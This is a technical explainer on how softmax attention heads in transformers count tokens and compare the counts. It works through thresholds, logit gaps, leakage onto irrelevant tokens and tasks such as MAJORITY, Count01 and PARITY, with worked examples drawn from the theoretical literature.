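# How softmax attention counts tokens and compares the counts

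## The task, and what an attention head computes

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a prediction, usually of the next symbol. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. Attention sets transformers apart from earlier networks. At each position in a text, the network takes a weighted average of information from other positions, using weights it computes from the text itself. A unit that does this is called an attention head, and each layer of a model has many of them.

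A single attention head can decide whether a text contains more tokens of one kind than of another. With some help, it can also decide whether the text contains at least a given number of tokens of one kind. It does this by averaging, even though an average alone doesn't give a count: a text of five 1s and a text of fifty 1s have the same average. A few lines of algebra show why the method works and where it fails.

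### From tokens to a weighted average

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. In commercial models a token is often a piece of a word, but theorists usually treat each character as one token, as the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) does. The string 10110 then has five tokens. Tokens with the same symbol form a token type, so this string has two types, the 1s and the 0s. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. The embedding depends only on the symbol unless the model adds a positional encoding, which is information about the token's position.

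A head multiplies the embeddings by three matrices to get queries, keys and values. The query comes from the query position, where the head is producing an output. The keys and values come from the tokens that the head averages over. The calculation has three steps.

1. Take the dot product of the query with each token's key and divide it by the square root of the key's length. The result is the token's attention logit, s.
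2. Raise e to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the sum of them all. This is the softmax function. It gives token j the attention weight e^{s_j} / Σ_k e^{s_k}. The weights are all positive and sum to 1.
3. Multiply each token's value by its weight and add up the products. The sum is the head's output.

Values are vectors in general, but for comparing two counts a single number per token is enough.

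Models that generate text use causal masking, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The mask sets the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity, so softmax gives them weights of exactly zero. The last position, where the model picks the next token, can draw on every token because none come later.

### The same average, grouped by token type

Suppose that a head sits in the first layer of a model without positional encodings, and fix the symbol at the query position. Two tokens of the same type then have the same embedding, hence the same key, the same logit and the same value. There is no need to add them up one by one. Write n_t for the number of tokens of type t that are visible from the query position, s_t for their common logit and v_t for their common value. The output of the head is

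y = (Σ n_t e^{s_t} v_t) / (Σ n_t e^{s_t}),

where both sums run over the token types. Everything about the text that can affect this head is in the counts n_t. The logits and values belong to the model and stay the same from one text to the next.

Take the string 10110, with the last token as the query position. There are three 1s and two 0s. Let all logits be 0, so that e^{s_t} = 1 for both types, and let the 1s have value 1 and the 0s value 0. Then

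y = (3 · 1 · 1 + 2 · 1 · 0) / (3 · 1 + 2 · 1) = 3/5 = 0.6.

The output is the share of 1s in the string. It exceeds 0.5 exactly when the 1s outnumber the 0s, so a later part of the network only has to check whether it exceeds 0.5. Unequal logits give the two types different weights. If the logit of the 1s rises to ln 2, about 0.69, each 1 weighs as much as two 0s and the output becomes 6/8 = 0.75.

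Every extra token enlarges the denominator and so lowers the weight of each individual token, but a token of type a always receives e^{s_a − s_b} times the weight of a token of type b, whatever else the text contains. Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) use this in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?* to characterise the heads of small trained transformers, because a few ratios between token types describe how a head distributes its attention on any input.

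### Proportions, not counts

Doubling every count in the formula doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the output does not change. The strings 10 and 1100 therefore give the same result for any choice of logits and values. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, use this pair to show why transformers have trouble reporting how many tokens a text contains. In their proof, each token's representation depends only on the ratio of 0s to 1s, however many layers there are. They attribute this to the normalisation in softmax. Because the weights must sum to 1, the length of the text cancels out.

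Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, had already proved a general version, which they named proportion invariance. If two strings contain every symbol in the same proportions, a transformer without positional encodings treats them alike. No such transformer can solve PARITY, the task of telling whether a string has an even number of a's, because it treats the strings a and aa alike and only aa has an even number.

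The result of Barbero and colleagues assumes no positional encodings and no causal mask. For a single first-layer head read at the last position, the mask makes no difference. With the values used above and equal logits, such a head returns 0.5 on both 10 and 1100. The mask matters once there is a second layer. With the mask, the first-layer outputs are 1 and 1/2 along the string 10, and 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 along 1100. A second head that averages these outputs returns 0.75 for the short string and about 0.79 for the long one.

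A simpler remedy is a token whose count never varies. Many models place a single beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of every text. Doubling the text does not double the BOS token, so the cancellation fails. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) points out that if all logits are equal, with value 1 for BOS and 0 for every other token, the head returns 1/(n+1) for a text of n further tokens. For example, it returns 1/3 for the text 10 and 1/5 for the text 1100. The output is still a proportion, but it determines the text's length.

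### Three counting tasks

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) defines a counting property as a set of strings that is closed under reordering, which means that shuffling a string's tokens doesn't change whether it belongs to the set. The paper's everyday example is the set of texts in which positive words outnumber negative ones. Three tasks of this kind cover most of what a single head can do with counts.

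MAJORITY, the simplest counting task, is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s than 0s. A tie counts as no. The task suits attention well because the answer depends only on the proportions of 0s and 1s.

Zsámboki and colleagues introduced Count01, a version of MAJORITY with distractions. The input begins with BOS, continues with any mixture of 0s, 1s and 2s, and ends with an equals sign. The model must write 4 if there are more 1s than 0s and 5 otherwise, and then end the text. After 10121= the answer is 4, since there are three 1s and one 0. After 0122= it is 5, because one 1 and one 0 make a tie. The 2s are irrelevant to the answer, but each one adds to the denominator of the average. Ending the text requires no counting, but a small transformer must do it with the same few weights it uses to compare the counts.

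The remaining task is to decide whether a text contains at least k tokens of type A, for a fixed number k. Because k is fixed, the answer can change when every count doubles. With k = 2, for example, the answer is no for the string A and yes for AA. By the argument above, a head without positional information or a reference token such as BOS returns the same output for both strings, so it must get one of them wrong.

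### Uniform, average-hard and softmax attention

Softmax is one of several rules for turning logits into weights, and much of the theory of transformers uses others. Uniform attention is the special case in which all logits are equal, so the head returns the plain average of the values. Setting the query and key matrices to zero produces this case. Average-hard attention, which some older papers call saturated attention or simply hard attention, splits all the weight equally among the tokens with the highest logit. Unique-hard attention puts all the weight on a single token, even when several tie for the highest logit.

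A string of three 1s, two 0s and five 2s shows how the rules differ. The 1s have value 1 and all other tokens have value 0. For uniform attention, all logits are equal. In the other rows of the table, the 0s and 1s have logit 3 and the 2s have logit 0. The head divides all logits by the temperature τ before applying softmax.

| Attention | Weight of each 0 or 1 | Weight of each 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
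| Uniform | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.1905 | 0.0095 | 0.5715 |
| Softmax, τ = 1/2 | 0.1995 | 0.0005 | 0.5985 |
| Average-hard | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

Only average-hard attention recovers the 0.6 that the string would give without its 2s. Softmax comes close, and gets closer at the lower temperature. Softmax becomes average-hard attention in the limit as the temperature goes to 0, and the textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) introduces average-hard attention this way. Unique-hard attention would return the value of one token, either 1 or 0, so it could not express a share. Unique-hard transformers can provably recognise only languages in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) notes that MAJORITY lies outside AC⁰, then solves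 it with one uniform head.

Kolaitis and Sengupta note that softmax is the only one of the hard and soft variants in wide practical use. Theorists use hard attention because it makes proofs tractable. Softmax weights are never exactly 0, except on masked tokens, and never exactly 1 unless there is only one token to attend to. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the tension between such weights and discrete tasks like arithmetic or logic, where a little attention on the wrong tokens at one step can cause an error at the next. Pérez and colleagues used hard attention because their proofs rely on exact rational numbers, and the exponential in softmax can produce irrational ones.

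Whether hard attention is a fair model of softmax attention is debatable. In its favour, *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) cites observations that trained transformers often focus on very few positions, though it calls the idealisation a stepping-stone. Against it, *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) points out that softmax attention can only approximate a weight of zero, while average-hard attention cannot give two tokens different non-zero weights. Because of these differences, a theorem about one kind of attention does not automatically hold for the other.

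Uniform attention avoids this difficulty. When all logits are equal, softmax and average-hard attention both give every token the weight 1/n at any temperature, as Sälzer and colleagues observe. A uniform head that solves MAJORITY under one definition therefore solves it under the other without approximation. For Count01, however, a softmax head can only approximately ignore the 2s by attention alone, because it can make their weight small but not zero.

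### What a hand-built transformer proves

Most of the results above come from constructive analysis. To prove that a transformer can perform a task, one chooses its weights by hand and shows algebraically that the output is correct for every input in question. *The Transformer Cookbook* collects such constructions, from averages and comparisons to whole algorithms. The method shows why the transformer works. It also covers inputs that no experiment has tried, under the proof's assumptions about length and numerical precision.

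A working language model gets its weights from training, which adjusts them little by little to reduce the model's error on examples. A proof that good weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Zsámboki and colleagues stress this gap between what an architecture can represent and what it can learn. They built a minimal Count01 head by hand, but their training runs did not reach it. The standard example is PARITY, for which hand-built transformers exist, given suitable positional encodings. Yet in experiments cited by the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), transformers learned MAJORITY and failed to learn PARITY.

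Impossibility proofs also apply to trained models. If no choice of weights lets a head distinguish 10 from 1100, training can't produce a head that does, unless the model has a BOS token, a positional encoding or something else that breaks the symmetry.

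## Choosing logits, values and a threshold for the comparison

A head outputs a number y, so answering a yes-or-no question requires a threshold θ. The answer is yes if y exceeds θ and no otherwise. Later parts of the network apply the threshold, for example through a bias term. Anyone building the head by hand has to choose the logits, the values and θ together, because a change in one can offset a change in another.

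### A head with a threshold is a weighted vote

Start from the output grouped by token type,

y = (Σ n_t e^{s_t} v_t) / (Σ n_t e^{s_t}).

The denominator is always positive, so multiplying both sides of y > θ by it keeps the direction of the inequality. This gives Σ n_t e^{s_t} v_t > θ Σ n_t e^{s_t}. Moving everything to the left,

y > θ exactly when Σ n_t e^{s_t}(v_t − θ) > 0.

Removing the division leaves a weighted sum of the counts. Each token of type t adds w_t = e^{s_t}(v_t − θ) to this sum. This weight is positive if v_t is above θ, negative if v_t is below θ, and zero if v_t is neutral, meaning equal to θ. The logit s_t affects only the size of the weight, not its sign, because e^{s_t} is positive.

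If the 1s in the string 10110 have value 1, the 0s have value 0, all logits are 0 and θ = 0.5, then each 1 contributes +0.5 and each 0 contributes −0.5. The total is 3 · 0.5 − 2 · 0.5 = 0.5, so the answer is yes. Raising the logit of the 1s to ln 2 makes each 1 contribute +1, and the total becomes 2.

Only the ratios between the votes matter for the decision, so many different settings give the same decisions. Adding a constant to every logit multiplies every vote by the same positive factor. Adding a constant to every value and to θ changes no vote at all. The threshold must lie between the smallest and largest values for the answer to depend on the text. The output always lies in that range because, as Zsámboki and colleagues note, it is a convex combination of the values. A threshold outside the range gives all types votes of the same sign, so the answer is the same for every text.

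The identity also gives the margin y − θ, the distance between the output and the threshold, as the total vote divided by the total weight Σ n_t e^{s_t}. One extra vote therefore moves the output less in a long text than in a short one.

### The ratio at which the answer flips

Suppose that only two types, A and B, occur in the text, with v_A > θ > v_B. The answer is yes when the As outvote the Bs:

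n_A e^{s_A}(v_A − θ) > n_B e^{s_B}(θ − v_B).

Dividing by the positive factors on each side gives

n_A/n_B > e^{s_B − s_A} (θ − v_B)/(v_A − θ).

(If there are no Bs, a single A is enough for a yes.) The right-hand side is a fixed number r, the ratio at which the decision flips. r depends on the logits only through their difference, s_A − s_B, and halves each time that difference increases by ln 2.

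With values 1 and 0, and g for the difference s_A − s_B, the rule becomes r = e^{−g} θ/(1 − θ). To test whether A outnumbers B, set r = 1 and solve for the threshold:

θ = e^g/(1 + e^g).

The correct threshold is 0.5 for g = 0, about 0.731 for g = 1, and about 0.909 for g = ln 10, where one A weighs as much as ten Bs. Equal logits are convenient but not required, as long as the threshold is adjusted for g. If the threshold stays at 0.5 while g = ln 2, the flip ratio falls to 1/2. The head then returns 4/7 on a string of two As and three Bs, which is above 0.5 and gives an incorrect yes.

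The hand-built Count01 head of Zsámboki and colleagues gives 1s a logit one higher than that of 0s. The values are N + 1 for 1s and N for 0s, where N is some large number. The matching threshold is N + e/(1 + e), or about N + 0.731, which is the threshold from the formula, shifted by N.

The same researchers tested how unequal a trained head's attention to 0s and 1s can be before its accuracy drops. They removed the head's attention to all other tokens, set the ratio of the two attention weights by hand, and fitted a new linear separator, which acts as a new threshold, to the head's outputs. Accuracy stayed almost perfect for ratios from 0.1 to 10 and fell sharply outside that range. The ratio rule explains the wide plateau, because the new threshold can compensate for the difference in logits. In exact arithmetic some threshold works at any ratio, so the rule alone doesn't explain the fall.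 But at extreme ratios almost all outputs lie close to the value of the favoured type, which leaves little space between them for a separator fitted to data.

### More than twice as many

The test "more than twice as many As as Bs" needs r = 2. With values 1 and 0 there are two simple ways to get it.

One way to test whether n_A > 2n_B is to keep the logits equal and raise the threshold to θ = 2/3, so that θ/(1 − θ) = 2. The output is the share of As, which exceeds 2/3 exactly when n_A > 2n_B. This is equivalent to adding 1/3 for each A, subtracting 2/3 for each B, and checking whether the total is positive.

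The other way is to keep θ at 1/2 and lower the logit of the As so that s_A − s_B = −ln 2. Each A then has half the weight of a B, and the output is (n_A/2)/(n_A/2 + n_B). It exceeds 1/2 when n_A/2 > n_B, the same condition as before. With s_B = 0, each A contributes +1/4 and each B contributes −1/2.

| Counts | Output with equal logits (θ = 0.667) | Output with s_A − s_B = −ln 2 (θ = 0.5) | Answer |
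|---|---|---|---|
| 3 As, 2 Bs | 0.600 | 0.429 | no |
| 4 As, 2 Bs | 0.667 | 0.500 | no |
| 5 As, 2 Bs | 0.714 | 0.556 | yes |

In both designs, each B counts against twice as much as each A counts in favour. The designs produce different outputs but the same decisions. The middle row falls exactly on the threshold in both columns because it has four As and two Bs. A third design uses equal logits and θ = 0, with a value of 1 for each A and −2 for each B.

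### Equal logits and MAJORITY

MAJORITY is the case r = 1, and its simplest solution gives every token the same logit, as in the uniform head of *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*. In that head, the value is (1, 0) for a 0 and (0, 1) for a 1. The head returns the share of 0s and the share of 1s, and the next step checks whether the share of 1s is larger. Subtracting the share of 0s from the share of 1s gives (n_1 − n_0)/n, which is also the output of a head with value +1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0. That output is compared with a threshold of 0.

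Equal logits also leave the most room for error in the threshold. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, worked out how much. In a string of odd length n = 2m + 1, the answer changes between m and m + 1 ones, so the threshold must fall between the outputs for these two counts. With values 1 and 0, the distance between them is

n / (n² + (n² − 1) sinh²(g/2)),

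where g is again the logit difference and sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which is zero only at g = 0. The distance is therefore at most 1/n, and it reaches 1/n only when the logits are equal. For strings of length five the numbers are as follows.

| Logit difference g | Output for two 1s | Output for three 1s | Room for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| ln 2 | 0.571 | 0.750 | 0.179 |
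| ln 10 | 0.870 | 0.938 | 0.068 |

At a fixed length, any threshold between the two outputs works. As strings grow, the interval between the outputs shrinks to e^g/(1 + e^g), so only that threshold works at every length.

Training does not necessarily produce equal logits. Elimadi (2026), in *What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY*, trained one-layer, one-head transformers whose embeddings were single numbers. In all ten softmax runs on odd-length strings, a token's logit was about 1.10 higher for tokens of its own type than for tokens of the other type. The model averages the head's outputs over all query positions, so the extra weight that 1s give to 1s and 0s give to 0s cancels on a tie. The models are small and the source is a personal blog post, but the results show that the textbook solution of equal logits is one of many that gradient descent could find.

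In the same experiments, accuracy depended heavily on the treatment of ties. Models trained on random even-length strings, about 22% of them ties labeled "no", reached 71% accuracy at length 100, compared with 96% without the ties. Elimadi attributes the drop to MAJORITY being undefined on ties, which disrupts the learning signal. A simpler possible explanation is a misplaced threshold. For a uniform head on strings of length 12, a tie gives 6/12 and the narrowest majority 7/12, so a threshold of 0.54 would fit the training data perfectly. At length 100, that threshold would wrongly reject strings with 51 to 54 ones, which are about 28% of random strings, leaving an accuracy of 72%. The match with the observed 71% may be a coincidence, since the trained models were not uniform heads.

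### Weighted sums over several types

The identity holds for any number of token types. For any coefficients a_t, a head with equal logits, values v_t = a_t and threshold θ = 0 tests whether Σ a_t n_t > 0, because its output is Σ a_t n_t divided by the length of the text. Sälzer and colleagues give the example n_a + n_b > 2n_c, for which the values are 1, 1 and −2. Alternatively, the logits can encode the sizes of the coefficients. With θ = 0, each token of a type with logit ln |a_t| and value +1 or −1, matching the sign of a_t, contributes a_t to the numerator of the output. Types with coefficient zero get value 0 and add nothing to the numerator, whatever their logit.

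Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, apply such a sum to Boolean expressions in prefix notation, where each operator comes before its operands. The value of a symbol is the number of operands it takes, minus one. A binary "and" has value 1, a negation has value 0, and the constants 0 and 1 have value −1. A start symbol adds 1, so the running sum is the number of operands still missing. For the expression "and, not, 0, 1", the sum rises from 1 to 2, stays at 2 for the negation, then falls to 1 and finally to 0, when the expression is complete. The head computes this sum divided by the current length.

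The last step of that procedure asks whether the sum equals zero, and a single threshold cannot answer that.

### What one inequality cannot decide

A head with one threshold can answer only questions of the form "is this weighted sum of counts positive?". Votes add up when two texts are joined, so if the total is zero or negative for each text, it is also zero or negative for the joined text. A question therefore can't have this form if its answer is no for each of two texts but yes for the joined text.

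No choice of logits, values and threshold can correctly test whether every string has equal numbers of As and Bs. The answer should be no for BAA and for BBA, but yes for BAABBA, which joins them and has three of each letter. Swapping the roles of yes and no doesn't help, because two totals with the same sign always add up to a total with that sign.

"A outnumbers both B and C" fails in the same way. The correct answer is no for BBBAA, where the Bs outnumber the As, and for CCCAA, where the Cs do. But it is yes for the joined string BBBAACCCAA, which has four As, three Bs and three Cs. All three strings end in A, so the query is the same. A BOS token would add a constant to the sum, since it occurs only once in the joined text, but the argument still works with slightly longer strings if we average the counts of the two texts instead of adding them.

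Both conditions are combinations of linear inequalities. Equality means that A is at least as frequent as B and B is at least as frequent as A. The head has no way to combine two comparisons.

### What a feed-forward layer and a second head add

In a transformer, a feed-forward layer usually follows the attention heads and works on each position separately. It computes several weighted sums of its inputs, replaces negative sums with 0 using the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), and adds up the results with a second set of weights. Each sum that passes through ReLU is a hidden unit.

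Two hidden units are enough to detect equality. Let d = (n_A − n_B)/n be the output of a uniform head with values +1 and −1. Then ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d) is the absolute value of d, which is zero only when the counts are equal. Bhattamishra and colleagues use this for brackets. Opening brackets have the value (+1, −1) and closing brackets have (−1, +1), so the head returns both d and −d. After the ReLU step, both numbers are zero exactly when the text has as many closing as opening brackets. *The Transformer Cookbook* by Yang and colleagues has a version with three hidden units that returns 1 when its input is 0, and 0 when the input is at least a tolerance ε away from 0. Unequal counts can put d as close to zero as 1/n, so ε must be at most 1/n.

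Testing whether A outnumbers both B and C takes two numbers per text, (n_A − n_B)/n and (n_A − n_C)/n. One number is not enough, even with a feed-forward layer, because all mixtures of the three types that give a head the same output lie on a straight line. The border between yes and no has a corner where the three types are equally frequent, and full straight lines cannot form such a border. With two numbers, the smaller is positive exactly when A outnumbers both B and C. Yang and colleagues compute the minimum of x and y with hidden units as x − ReLU(x − y). For four As, three Bs and three Cs, both numbers are 0.1, so the answer is yes. For two As and three Bs, they are −0.2 and 0.4, so the minimum is negative and the answer is no. Taking the maximum instead tests whether A outnumbers at least one of B and C.

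The two numbers can come from two heads, or from one head whose values are pairs. In exact arithmetic, one head is enough for any collection of linear comparisons, because the values can compensate for the logits. Setting v_t = θ + w_t e^{−s_t} gives type t the vote w_t. The course notes *Transformers with softmax attention* (2024) instead use uniform attention to compute each count divided by the length of the text, and the feed-forward layer to multiply these fractions by the coefficients and compare the sum with zero. The same fractions can then be used in many different inequalities.

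Adding a second head with its own logits makes it possible to test conditions that are not linear in the counts. Suppose one head returns n_A/(n_A + n_C), giving no weight to the Bs, and another returns n_B/(n_B + n_C), giving no weight to the As. Average-hard attention does this exactly whenever the text contains a C, and softmax does it approximately. Multiplying out the denominators shows that the sum of the two outputs exceeds 1 exactly when n_A n_B > n_C². With five As, one B and two Cs, the sum is 5/7 + 1/3, about 1.05, and n_A n_B = 5 is greater than n_C² = 4.

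The size of a feed-forward layer also limits the string lengths on which it can solve PARITY. Suppose one head reads a string of 0s and 1s of length n. As the number of 1s rises from 0 to n, the head's output moves along a line from the value of the 0s to the value of the 1s. The correct answer flips at every step, but each hidden unit can switch on or off only once along the line. Zhu and Chiang conclude that a layer with h hidden units cannot solve PARITY for strings longer than h + 1, so a layer with eight units fails from length ten onwards.

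With more attention layers, a transformer can test many more conditions. Sälzer and colleagues proved that softmax transformers without positional encodings can decide any Boolean combination of polynomial inequalities in the counts, even with uniform attention in every layer. One of their examples is a condition on the product of the counts of "nvidia", "intel" and "deal", which is large only when all three words are frequent.

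## When other tokens can be neglected

Most texts contain tokens that should have no effect on the comparison, like the 2s in Count01. Softmax still gives each of them some weight. The designer of a head can keep them from changing the answer in four ways: giving them a low logit, giving them a neutral value, making them contribute the same amount to every text, or masking them.

### A low logit leaves a shift

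Suppose that a head compares As with Bs, and that each A adds w to the weighted sum of counts while each B subtracts w. Dividing the whole sum by w shows that the answer is yes exactly when

n_A − n_B + S > 0, with S = Σ n_t w_t / w,

where the sum in S runs over the irrelevant types only. S is a shift measured in votes, one vote being the contribution of a single counted token. The head gets every lead larger than |S| right, whichever type is ahead.

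Now let there be one irrelevant type, with a logit that lies γ below the logit of A. Each of its tokens contributes e^{−γ} |v_irr − θ| / |v_A − θ| votes in one direction or the other. For n_irr such tokens, the shift stays below one vote when

γ > ln(n_irr · |v_irr − θ| / |v_A − θ|).

Under this condition, the head correctly identifies the more frequent type whenever it leads by one token. The gap γ is measured from type A's logit because the formula contains A's distance from the threshold. If A and B have different logits, measuring the gap from B's logit and replacing A's distance with |v_B − θ| gives the same condition.

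Suppose there are again three 1s and two 0s, the 1s have value 1, the 0s and 2s have value 0, θ = 0.5 and γ = 3. All values are equally far from the threshold, so the condition is n_2 < e³, or about 20.1. With twenty 2s, the head returns 0.5004 and the answer is yes. With twenty-one, it returns 0.4962 and the answer is incorrectly no. The limit on n_2 is the same for 503 ones and 502 zeros, because the number of counted tokens does not appear in S. The required gap γ grows slowly with the number of 2s, from 6.9 for a thousand to 13.8 for a million. In the hand-built Count01 head, the condition is n_2 ≪ e^N.

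The shift pushes the head towards either yes or no, so it causes only one kind of error. In the example, the 2s have a value below the threshold, so they push the head towards no. With a hundred 2s and γ = 3, S is −4.98, and the head wrongly rejects texts where the 1s lead by one to four. It still answers correctly when the 1s lead by five or more, when there is a tie, and when the 0s lead. If the 2s had value 1 instead, S would be +4.98, and the head would wrongly accept ties and texts where the 1s trail by up to four.

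Any positive shift lifts a tie above the threshold, so a single 2 with value 1 is enough to make a tie count as a majority. To test for a strict majority, irrelevant tokens should therefore have values at or below the threshold. Alternatively, a token that occurs once in every text can contribute minus half a vote, which keeps ties below the threshold and leads of one above it as long as |S| is less than one half. Irrelevant types on opposite sides of the threshold partly cancel, but the designer can't rely on this because the text determines their counts.

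Trained heads can be accurate with modest score gaps. Zsámboki and colleagues found that the successful heads in their Count01 models, those with more than 98% accuracy under a fitted separator, gave a 0 more than ten times the weight of a 2. For two heads plotted in detail, the ratios were about 40 and 29. A ratio of 40 corresponds to a score gap of ln 40, or about 3.7. The test texts had up to 200 2s, so at that ratio the 2s can shift the result by up to five votes if a 2's value is as far from the threshold as a 1's. This reduces accuracy only slightly because close counts are rare. The researchers drew the numbers of 0s and 1s at random between 151 and 200, and if each number is equally likely, the 1s lead by one to five in only 9% of texts.

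### How much weight leaks

The leaked weight, the share of attention that goes to irrelevant tokens, is a second way to measure the effect of a low logit. For m counted tokens with a common logit and k irrelevant tokens that lie γ below them, it is

k e^{−γ} / (m + k e^{−γ}).

If the leaked weight is L, the head returns 1 − L times the output of average-hard attention plus L times the value of the irrelevant tokens. Unlike the shift, the leak depends on the number of counted tokens, because they share a fixed total weight with the irrelevant ones. For k = 1000, keeping the leak to 1% requires a gap of about 11.5 with one counted token and 6.9 with a hundred.

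Published constructions often use a simpler bound. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang et al.) considers a head that should read one of n tokens. The absolute differences between its softmax weights and the hard-attention weights add up to at most 2ne^{−γ}. If the values are 0 and 1 and no text is longer than N, a logit gap of ln 8N keeps the output within 1/4 of the right value, which is close enough for a feed-forward layer to round it. For N = 1000, that gap is 9.0. The exact formula, with m = 1 and k = 999, gives a leak of 1/4 at a gap of 8.0, so the simpler bound overestimates the required gap by about 1.

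The leak doesn't have to grow with the length of the text if the logits keep falling with distance. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* proves this for a head whose logits drop by at least γ for every step away from one chosen position. The error is then at most 4e^{−γ} times the largest value, at any length. A counting head can't use this pattern, because it must give a distant 1 the same weight as a nearby one.

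The answer can be wrong even when the leak is small. In the following table, the gap is always 5, the irrelevant tokens have value 0, and the threshold is 0.5. The 1s lead by one in every row, so the correct answer is always yes.

| 1s and 0s | Irrelevant tokens | Leaked weight | Shift in votes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 100 | 5.8% | −0.67 | yes |
| 51 and 50 | 1,000 | 6.3% | −6.7 | no |
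| 501 and 500 | 10,000 | 6.3% | −67 | no |

The counted tokens make up about a tenth of each text, so the leak levels off while the shift grows in proportion to the text's length. A constant gap is enough for two more modest goals. The first is to keep the leak below a fixed percentage when the counted tokens are a fixed share of the text. At a share of 10%, a gap of 6.8 holds the leak to 1% at every length. The second is to make correct decisions when the lead is always at least a fixed share of the text. If that share is 1% of all tokens, a gap of ln 100, about 4.6, is enough, provided the irrelevant values are no further from the threshold than the counted ones.

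Another solution is to limit the input length. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) gives a construction in which, under average-hard attention, the correct output symbol scores at least 1 higher than any other. It then shows that softmax gives the same answers on inputs up to a certain length.

### What a wide gap costs

A wide gap between logits requires large queries and keys. Each logit is a dot product divided by a temperature τ, usually the square root of the number of dimensions in the key. Two logits from the same query therefore differ by at most 2‖q‖‖k‖/τ, where ‖q‖ is the magnitude of the query and ‖k‖ is the magnitude of the largest key. With 64-dimensional keys, τ is 8, so a gap of 11.5 requires ‖q‖‖k‖ to be at least 46. In *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) use a bound of this kind to show that all weights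 stay close to uniform unless the vectors are large relative to the temperature.

Lowering the temperature widens the gap without changing the vectors, but it makes the weights more sensitive. A token's weight changes fastest when it has half of the attention, at 1/(4τ) times the rate of its dot product with the query (before the division by τ). Mudarisov and colleagues argue that this makes training volatile at low temperatures, and they observed gradients growing in proportion to 1/τ in experiments on the language model GPT-2. The opposite problem arises once a head ignores the irrelevant tokens well, because training then gains little from widening the gap further. A small increase in γ reduces a leak L at the rate L(1 − L), which is only about 0.01 per unit of γ when L is 1%.

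A lower temperature also magnifies differences that the designer wants to keep small. In one of the successful heads of Zsámboki and colleagues, a 0 had 0.95 times the weight of a 1 and about 40 times the weight of a 2. Halving the temperature squares both ratios. A 2 would then have a negligible 1/1600 of the weight of a 0, but a 0 would have only 0.90 times the weight of a 1. With a threshold set for the old ratio, the head's answer would change at 95 ones per 100 zeros, so it would wrongly output a majority of 1s for 96 ones and 100 zeros.

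### A neutral value removes the shift

If the irrelevant tokens have a value equal to θ, their contribution to the weighted sum is zero. With values +1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for everything else and θ = 0, the output is

y = (n_A − n_B) / (n_A + n_B + k e^{−γ}),

assuming A and B have the same logit. The sign of y is correct for any number of irrelevant tokens and any gap, even a gap of zero, and a tie gives exactly 0.

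The gap still affects the margin, because irrelevant tokens enlarge the denominator. With 51 As, 50 Bs, 10,000 irrelevant tokens and equal logits, the margin is 1/10,101, or about 0.0001. With γ = 5, the irrelevant tokens together weigh as much as 67 counted tokens, and the margin rises to 0.006. Without irrelevant tokens, it would be 0.0099. In the last row of the earlier table, the same gap and the same number of irrelevant tokens gave a wrong answer because the irrelevant tokens' value was not neutral.

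The value of the irrelevant tokens must be exactly or almost exactly neutral. In this example, with equal logits, an error of 0.0001 in that value adds up to a whole vote over 10,000 irrelevant tokens. With γ = 5, the error can reach 0.0148 before that happens. The neglect condition covers both cases because it depends on the product of e^{−γ} and the value's distance from the threshold. A designer can therefore combine a moderately low logit with a roughly neutral value.

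Neutrality is easier to achieve when values are pairs of numbers. The threshold is then a straight line in the plane, with three coefficients. Three conditions determine them: a 1 contributes one vote for yes, a 0 contributes one vote for no, and a 2 contributes nothing. A solution exists unless the three values lie on a straight line. This may explain the results of an experiment in which Zsámboki and colleagues used heads with two-dimensional values. They gave 0s and 1s equal attention, changed the attention to 2s by hand, and fitted a new separator each time. Accuracy was highest when the 2s received the least attention, but average accuracy stayed above 80% even when a 2 had a hundred times the weight of a 0.

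*Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (Hayakawa and Sato, 2024) describes a transformer that uses signed values to compute how deeply a position in a text is nested inside brackets. This depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Opening brackets of every kind have value 1 and closing brackets have value −1, and a BOS token provides the reference that turns the average of these values into a depth.

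A neutral value makes the head's values specific to one comparison. If the threshold changes from 1/2 to 2/3, the neutral value changes too. A token type that is irrelevant to one comparison may matter to another, and the head then needs a separate number in its values for each comparison.

### Fixed contributions and masks

Some irrelevant tokens, like BOS and the equals sign in Count01, occur equally often in every text. Zsámboki and colleagues conclude that these tokens cannot affect how well a line separates the outputs, however much attention they get.

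That conclusion is too strong for a head whose value is a single number, because the BOS token adds a fixed number of votes. If it adds −3, the head rejects leads of one, two and three at every length. Moving the threshold doesn't fix this, because it also changes the ratio at which As outweigh Bs. Giving BOS a neutral value would fix it, as would a second token that occurs once and adds +3. With two-dimensional values, the separator can cancel the fixed votes itself, provided the 2s already have a logit low enough to be neglected.

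Even a neutral BOS token can reduce the margin. If its logit is 5 higher than that of the counted tokens, it gets as much attention weight as 148 of them. With 51 As and 50 Bs, whose values are +1 and −1, this BOS token reduces the margin from 0.0099 to 0.0040.

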